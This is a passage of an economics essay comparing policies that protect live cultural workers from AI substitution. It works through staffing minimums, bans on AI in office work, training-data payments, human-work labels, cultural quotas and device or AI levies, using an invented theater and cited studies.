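| Kind of rule | Cost of live culture | Cost of AI-made alternatives | Who benefits first | Illustration: theater's gap in year 10, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing minimum or ban on AI performers | Unchanged until a cheaper substitute exists | Unchanged | Performers and crew | 4.81 |
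| Ban on AI in supporting work | Higher | Unchanged | Office staff, designers, translators | 6.34 |
| Consent and pay for replicas | Unchanged | Higher for copies of real people | Recorded performers | 4.81 |
| Pay for training data | Unchanged | Little change once a model exists | Owners of existing work | 4.81 |
| Label for human work | Higher by the cost of checking | Unchanged | Anyone who qualifies | 4.81, less any extra ticket income |
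| Levy for a culture fund | Unchanged | Higher if charged on output | Anyone the fund supports | 4.81, less the theater's grant |

A condition on a public grant can contain any of these requirements, but it binds only organizations that take the money.

### Keeping AI out of the office

Over the ten years, a ban on AI in supporting work costs the theater about $8.7m in lost savings and leaves its costs 15 percent higher at the end than they would be without the ban. Even if AI cut supporting hours by only 15 to 20 percent by 2031, the ban would cost the theater $0.4m to $0.55m that year.

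The theater could hardly recover $1.52m from its audience. It would have to earn 28 percent more, and by Felton's estimates orchestras gain very little revenue from higher prices. With a grant fixed at $5m, the ban turns a surplus of $0.19m in year ten into a shortfall of $1.34m. Closing that gap from the stage budget would mean cutting 18 percent of live labor, or about 11 of 60 people, and this estimate leaves out the ticket sales the theater would lose as a result. So a rule meant to protect cultural workers could put performers out of work.

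The ban protects some of the people with the clearest losses so far, including designers, copywriters and translators. But their fees are a small part of the $2.5m. A funder could require human translators and poster designers but let software write the donor reports, which would cost a fraction as much as the ban.

### Minimum numbers of musicians and child care workers

Staffing minimums on stage cost nothing while no substitute for live performers exists, but Broadway producers had a substitute for pit musicians. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported an estimate that the 2003 settlement, which cut the minimum at the largest theaters by six or seven chairs, would save producers at least $600,000 a year. If that is the saving at each theater, a chair in the pit cost roughly $90,000 a year. With real pay growing 2 percent a year, that chair would cost nearly 50 percent more after 20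 years, so a minimum that prevents a saving gets more expensive every year.

Many productions hire more players than they have to. Of 78 new musicals since *Hamilton*, 34 had bands larger than their theater's minimum, according to BroadwayWorld's *Where Did the Big Broadway Bands Go?* (2025). Right after the settlement, *Wicked* hired 24 players when the minimum was 18, as Delia pointed out in the union's magazine (*More Musicians, Better Reviews*, 2004).

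The rule causes the most trouble when a small show needs a large theater, because the minimum depends on the theater and not on the score. According to Local 802 AFM's *The History of Broadway Theatre Minimums*, the minimum stopped being tied even to the number of seats sometime between 1966 and 1972. The median new musical has 10 players. Producers can apply for a waiver, and 18 musicals received one in ten years, including some written for guitars and synthesizers. Without a waiver, opponents call hiring players a show doesn't need "padding the payroll", as a producer put it in New Music USA's *A View from a Broadway Producer*. Only one of the 13 new musicals with 18 or more players had earned back its investment, compared with 15 of all 78 new musicals. This is weak evidence against big bands, because shows that hire them tend to spend more on everything else, and some of the 13 were still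 running.

Child care has better statistics, since American states limit how many children each worker may look after. *Empowering the New American Worker* (2022), from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an estimate by Thomas and Gorry that allowing one more child per worker would cut the price of center-based care by 9 to 20 percent. Hotz and Xiao (2011) found in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care* that regulation reduced the number of centers, especially in poorer areas, and raised quality, especially in richer ones.

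Newer work found less harm. Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, used data from 2011 to 2017 and found no statistically significant effect on the number of providers in a county. Only seven states and Washington, D.C., changed their staffing ratios in that time, by 12 percent at most, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also explain why a staffing minimum need not shrink the market. It raises costs, but it also reassures parents, who can't check staffing all day and may buy more care as a result.

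The same could happen in a theater, but only where the audience can't tell whether the performers are live. Anyone can count the actors, but few people can tell whether the strings in the orchestra pit are live, so a guaranteed live band might sell some tickets that a promise in the program would not.

### Replicas and training data

Consent rules for digital replicas raise the price of copying a particular performer, so an advertiser who must pay an actor's usual fee for a cloned voice saves little more than studio time. The invented theater's cast stood to lose $0.5m a year of studio income to AI. If replica rules preserved half of it, the theater would face $0.25m less pressure to raise the fees it pays them, at no cost to its funders. But advertisers can also use a synthetic voice that imitates nobody, and more expensive replicas make that option more attractive. The rules therefore give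 the most help to performers whom audiences recognize.

Payment for training data sounds like it should protect creators' sales too. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, show how it can do the reverse. Their model describes a website like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also generates pictures with AI trained on them. In simplified form, a photographer stays on the site if

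payout rate × (own sales + share of AI sales) ≥ cost of taking part

Suppose a site with two photographers has a payout rate of 30 percent and sells $200 of AI pictures, and taking part costs a photographer $30. If the site pays nothing for training, the less talented photographer leaves and withdraws her training data unless she sells $100 of her own work, so the site keeps the price of photographs low enough for her to make those sales. If the site has to share AI revenue equally between the two, her share of AI sales is $100, which earns her $30 even if she sells no photographs. The site no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of photographs and customers switch to AI pictures.

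The AI pictures are equally good and cost the same in both cases. Both photographers earn more when the site pays for training, while customers are worse off. As AI improves, the site keeps raising the price of photographs until AI serves the whole market and the photographers' income comes from their data.

This result depends on the site losing something when a photographer leaves. A developer that has already copied the pictures from the open web has no sales to protect, so a duty to pay would simply transfer money. Deals between companies also reach few people. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a think tank's proposal for collective payment, points out that licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes economic models that distinguish small AI models, whose makers can license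 a known collection, from AI models trained on the whole web, for which licensing in advance isn't feasible. Copyright protection raises welfare in the first case and has an ambiguous effect in the second.

Licensing payments to stage performers would probably be small because most have few recordings to license. These payments would be for past work and would not create new roles.

### Labels that audiences can check

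A label is the only kind of rule here that could raise what audiences pay, and only if they believe it. Suppose people would pay $2 more for a musical with a live band than for the same show with recorded music, and the band costs $1.50 a ticket. If half of the shows that advertise a band use recordings and nobody can tell which, a buyer who knows this will pay only $1 extra. The honest shows then lose 50 cents on each ticket, so some of them drop the band. That makes the claim worth even less, and more shows drop their bands until it is worth nothing.

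McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that checking the finished work will not be enough, because detection tools are unreliable and most work will mix human and machine effort. They want records of who made the final decisions and who is accountable, without constant monitoring of workers. They also want workers to be able to move those records between platforms, because otherwise the platform that certifies the work could keep the premium. They concede that the market for certified human work may pay well and still employ few people.

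The cost of a label would depend on how much of a theater's work it covered. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions by Mandel and Imas in which even slight AI involvement greatly reduced what people would pay for art. If theatergoers felt the same, an AI-made poster could undermine the label, and a theater would have to give up AI in the office to keep it. The label would then need to raise ticket income by 28 percent to break even in year ten, which is very unlikely given how little extra people paid for human work in the experiments with stories and games. A label covering only the people on stage would cost almost nothing, and each 1 percent it added to earnings would bring in $55,000.

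### Quotas for French songs and Korean films

A streaming service or a funder could also reserve part of its program for work made by people. Governments have long done this for national work, with mixed results.

French law requires radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, usually 35 or 40 percent, during the hours when most people listen. Kyle and Niu's *Strategic responses to cultural quotas* (2017) examined 11.5 million plays on 34 stations between 2013 and 2016. The quota raised the airtime of French songs, as shown by the pop station Fun Radio, which played very few of them outside the regulated hours. But most stations fell short of the quota, and private stations played French songs when fewer people were listening. Regulators recorded 7 to 10 violations a year and punished them mildly. The separate quota for new music changed little, because stations already played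 more than it required.

The airtime also went to a few hits. Ten songs made up 74 percent of the French music on the station NRJ, according to culture ministry figures reported in The Independent. A rule that counted minutes of human music on a streaming service could have the same result, with a few stars filling the quota and everyone else on sleep playlists.

In 2006, under American pressure during trade talks, South Korea reduced its protection for domestic films by halving the number of days on which cinemas had to show them, from 146 to 73. *Impact of Cutback of Screen Quota in Korean Movie Market* (Kim, 2011) compares the three years before the cut with the three years after. The average audience for a Korean film fell from 1.11 million to 0.64 million, which Kim attributes to the quota cut. But the number of Korean films in the sample rose from 222 to 342, many of them low-budget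 productions. This increase explains most of the fall in the average, since the total audience for Korean films fell by 11 percent.

Without a comparison country, it is hard to attribute even that 11 percent to the quota. *The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance* found that the quota had not helped Korean films and that their success came from budgets, reviews and the number of screens. Parc (2016) puts Korean films' average share of the home market at 54 percent over a decade, most of it after the quota was cut. I read this as evidence that the quota mattered little once Korean films were popular, though it may have mattered more in the 1990s, when they were not.

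Domestic music has remained popular in many countries, although defenders of quotas fear for cultural diversity. A study of music charts in 22 countries since 1960, summarized by Nesta, found that the domestic share of music consumption was high and had, if anything, grown since 1990. These findings should reassure French singers worried about American imports, but they are less reassuring about AI, because it can generate songs in French.

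### Levies that pay into culture funds

Many countries add a small charge to the price of phones, computers and other devices that can copy music and films, and pass the money to creators. These private-copying levies raised €1.06bn worldwide in 2024, according to Wiggin's *Private copying schemes*. That is just over 1 percent of what EU governments alone spend on cultural services. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* puts the cost at €2 to €5 per family member a year. CISAC represents the societies that collect the money, so it has reason to stress that people barely notice the charge.

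Authors' and composers' societies in CISAC received €379m of levy income in 2024, 3 percent of all they collected. More than 20 countries have laws that direct some levy money to social and cultural purposes, including artists' pensions, training and festivals. This portion can fund live performance, much as record royalties have paid for free concerts through the American musicians' trust fund since the 1940s.

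Like arts grants that only keep up with inflation, these levies fall behind the cost of live labor. Their total in 2023–24 was about the same in real terms as in 2007–2010, because it depends on device sales and on rates that governments seldom raise. If a culture fund gave the invented theater a steady $0.5m a year, the money would cover 8.3 percent of its live labor costs now and 6.8 percent in year ten. A levy set as a share of AI companies' revenue would probably grow much faster, at least for some years.

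Britain has no such levy. In October, leaders of its collecting societies asked for a charge of 1 to 3 percent on devices, which advocates expect to raise £250m to £300m a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence* (2026). That is roughly £4 a person, which is toward the top of CISAC's range but not implausible.

Whether a levy affects competition or only raises money depends on what is charged. A developer that pays once to train a model has no reason to charge more for each song it generates afterward, but a charge on each generated song raises its price and gives the human version a slight advantage. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that Germany, in a paper of November 27, proposed payments tied to AI output that competes with human work. Deciding which output competes will be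 difficult. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a tax on companies that collect data may miss those that profit most from the data, while a tax on companies that deploy AI misses the collectors. It also suggests credits for firms that pay creators directly.

A levy on AI revenue, with a fixed share set aside for live work, seems the most useful of these measures to a theater. It raises none of the theater's costs, and its proceeds grow with the industry that is drawing the audience away.

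### What protection buys, and for whom

Unions value a rule partly for what they can get in exchange for loosening it. Broadway's musicians gave up chairs in 2003 in return for stronger protection against virtual orchestras. The minimums have not changed since, and according to BroadwayWorld, a recent contract brought the largest raise in the union's history. Office staff could use a contract clause against AI in the same way, whereas a ban written into law or a grant agreement would give them nothing to trade. If they let the theater adopt AI in return for half of the savings, they would have $0.76m in year ten for retraining, shorter hours or higher pay.

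Protection might also keep open the jobs in which artists learn. Kim reports that film students used to take time off to work on sets when Korean production was booming, and did so less after the quota cut. That is a teacher's observation, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. If the effect is real, it is a reason to protect assistants' jobs or pay for traineeships. Payments for training data would do little for beginners, who have no back catalog.

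Opponents of protective rules expect higher prices and fewer productions. The child care research supports their prediction about prices but is divided on supply. In recorded media, the model of photographers on Shutterstock also predicts that customers would pay more. A subsidized theater is more likely to shorten its season than to raise its prices, since higher prices would bring in little extra revenue.

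Their other complaint is that protection helps people who already have jobs. Levy money could go into higher pay wherever a strong union bargains with a fund's main beneficiary, as Flanagan's research suggests some gifts to orchestras did. A fund can limit this by paying for extra performances or trainees instead of adding to general budgets. A Broadway minimum has no such safeguard. It requires 18 musicians in a large theater, so a composer with a ten-player score has to win a waiver, find a smaller house or pay for eight players the music doesn't need.
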